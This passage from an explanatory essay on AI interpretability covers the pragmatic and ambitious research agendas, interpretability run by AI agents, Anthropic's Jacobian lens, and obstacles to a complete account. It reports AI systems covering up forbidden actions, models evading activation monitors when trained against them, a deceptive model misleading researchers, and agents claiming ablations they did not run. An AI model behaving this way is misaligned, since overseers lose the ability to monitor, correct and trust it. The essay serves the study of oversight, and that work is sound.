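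Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour, such as attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the simple methods that Google DeepMind's team recommends trying first. If it becomes less useful, researchers will have to rely more on activations, but monitoring activations for particular problems doesn't require a complete account either.

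*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new approach rewards the wrong work. Interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Smith and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask others to find it. This is a fair test of whether a method can find things, but it doesn't test whether the method can show that nothing is left to find, which requires a complete account of the model.

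### The case for aiming at a complete account

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse networks, defends the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. The values are clues, but together they can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

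Gao's evidence of progress comes from circuits. A 2022 account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names included more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not cover the MLPs. In the sparse networks, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. However, Gao says that randomly chosen neurons in these networks, which a complete account would also have to explain, are not nearly as interpretable as those in the published circuits.

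A commenter on the essay doubts that anyone could have such an account, because models contain more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Perhaps it is enough that a person could answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, that person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. If an answer only needs to be well supported, the commenter sees little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches.

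That last step goes too far, because well-supported answers can differ a lot in quality. Another commenter points out that if developers train a model against a warning signal from its activations, they also encourage it to hide whatever sets off the signal. Developers who knew what caused the bad behaviour could correct the cause instead. Finding the cause would require a deeper understanding of the model than monitoring does, though not necessarily a complete one.

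Amodei was more optimistic than either commenter. In the 2025 essay, he set Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. It is too early to judge the longer forecast. As for the 2027 goal, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that methods for monitoring activations still had to be improved, evaluated and deployed. Anthropic could meet both goals without explaining the whole model, because detecting most problems is a lower standard.

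### Experiments run by AI agents

The newest argument for trying to understand large models fully is that AI agents can do the work instead of people. Cammarata proposes studying neurons and circuits directly and running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles. If each took a person an hour to study, the whole model would take about 1,600 working years. Ten thousand AI agents working at the same speed would take two weeks.

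The number of combinations grows much faster. The same model has about 5.4 trillion pairs of poles, and testing them all at an hour per pair would take those agents around 60,000 years. Researchers can use the weights to rule out pairs that have too little effect on each other to be worth testing, so far fewer need testing. But a behaviour can depend on much larger groups of poles.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates automated interpretability research. It checks whether a study followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. In some cases, agents claimed to have run ablations, but the code showed otherwise. Repeating the experiments can catch an invented ablation,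 but it is harder to judge whether a real one supports the conclusion. According to the talk, nobody yet has good tools for checking the evaluation agents themselves.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that the case for automation depends on whether a computer can verify progress. A computer can verify descriptions of single neurons. Goodfire's test replaces a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description, and a wrong description would produce poor replacements even if an agent had invented evidence for it. No comparable test exists for a claim that a list of mechanisms is complete, so agents could produce such claims much faster than anyone could check them.

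The choice of checker matters too, because a deceptive model might also mislead researchers about a copy of itself. The blogger tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026) that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If that is right, researchers could check a new model with an older one that they trust more. But a strong model may have concepts that a weaker one lacks, and these would be the hardest for the weaker model to describe.

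People can judge an explanation by what it helps them notice. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor who receives a prediction from a medical model. By its standard, a good explanation lets the doctor spot a mistake if there is one. Researchers could test this by giving doctors explanations of both right and wrong predictions and counting how many errors they catch. Explanations that only sounded convincing would do badly on this test.

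### Reading concepts at middle layers

Researchers can also describe a model at a coarser level, without tracing individual neurons or circuits. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, lists the concepts that a model represents at a middle layer. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it gives the amount by which each possible output word becomes more or less likely when one changes each activation slightly. These rates differ from one text to another, so the method averages them over many positions in many texts:

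word scores = average Jacobian × activations

Suppose a layer has two activations. Raising the first makes the word "France" more likely in almost any text, and the word's score rises at a rate of 0.5 in a text about Bordeaux and 0.3 in one about Tuscany. The second activation represents wine, and its rates are 0.4 in the Bordeaux text and −0.4 in the Tuscany text. The average rate is 0.4 for the first activation and 0 for the second. If the activations on a new prompt are 2 and 1, the score for "France" is 0.4 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 0.8. The wine activation adds nothing to this score because its effect depended on the subject of the text and averaged out to zero.

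Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens includes the average effect of the later layers, so it can pick up intermediate steps. For example, when someone asks Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens can pick up "France", although neither the question nor the answer names the country. When Anthropic's researchers inserted a different country at this step, Claude's answer changed to that country's currency.

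Such an experiment supports the claim that the model uses a particular concept on the way to an answer. It doesn't show how the model gets from the tower to France, or from France to the euro. Failing to find a concept with the lens is also poor evidence that the concept is absent, because the lens, like the logit lens, describes everything in terms of output words.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the averaging also causes errors, because some positions contribute very noisy rates. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. It also filters out words that seem spurious. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. However,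 with more filtering, we can conclude less from a concept's absence in the output.

### Three obstacles to a complete account

The most obvious obstacle to full understanding is the number of parts. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be 3 per cent of that. If Cammarata is right that neurons are the natural units, a model like Qwen3-32B has only a few million parts to describe. Either way, AI agents are better placed to overcome this obstacle than the others.

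Some parts of a model may have no short description. A list of capital cities has no short description, for example, but anyone can read it and check each entry. The neurons that ARC could not explain in its 432-parameter network are harder to understand, even though there are only 11, because most have dense connections that don't divide into separate entries. More agents would help only if a readable description exists.

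There is no agreed test of whether an explanation of a network is complete, even when the network has few parts and each is easy to describe. Tens of thousands of rival interpretations fitted the tiny XOR network. For large models, researchers often report how accurately they can reconstruct activations. Smith and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving this measure for sparse autoencoders, then found they could not say what a lower but still nonzero error meant.

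Gao agrees that there is no watertight definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can make progress without one. One of the stricter tests is causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. According to OpenAI's account of the quotation-mark circuit, only the type of opening mark determines the closing one, so activations from another text with the same type of mark should work equally well. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A test on which every method scores zero can't show which is closest to succeeding.

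Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives. This would make it easier to say how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the alternatives researchers have considered, but it would not show whether they have missed any.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay also suggested that researchers might find a good explanation for each small group of inputs without ever finding one that covers them all. Explaining ordinary rides is enough to check the claim that TaxiGPT uses a map, but checking that a model contains no mechanism for deception would require explaining groups that together include every input the model could receive.
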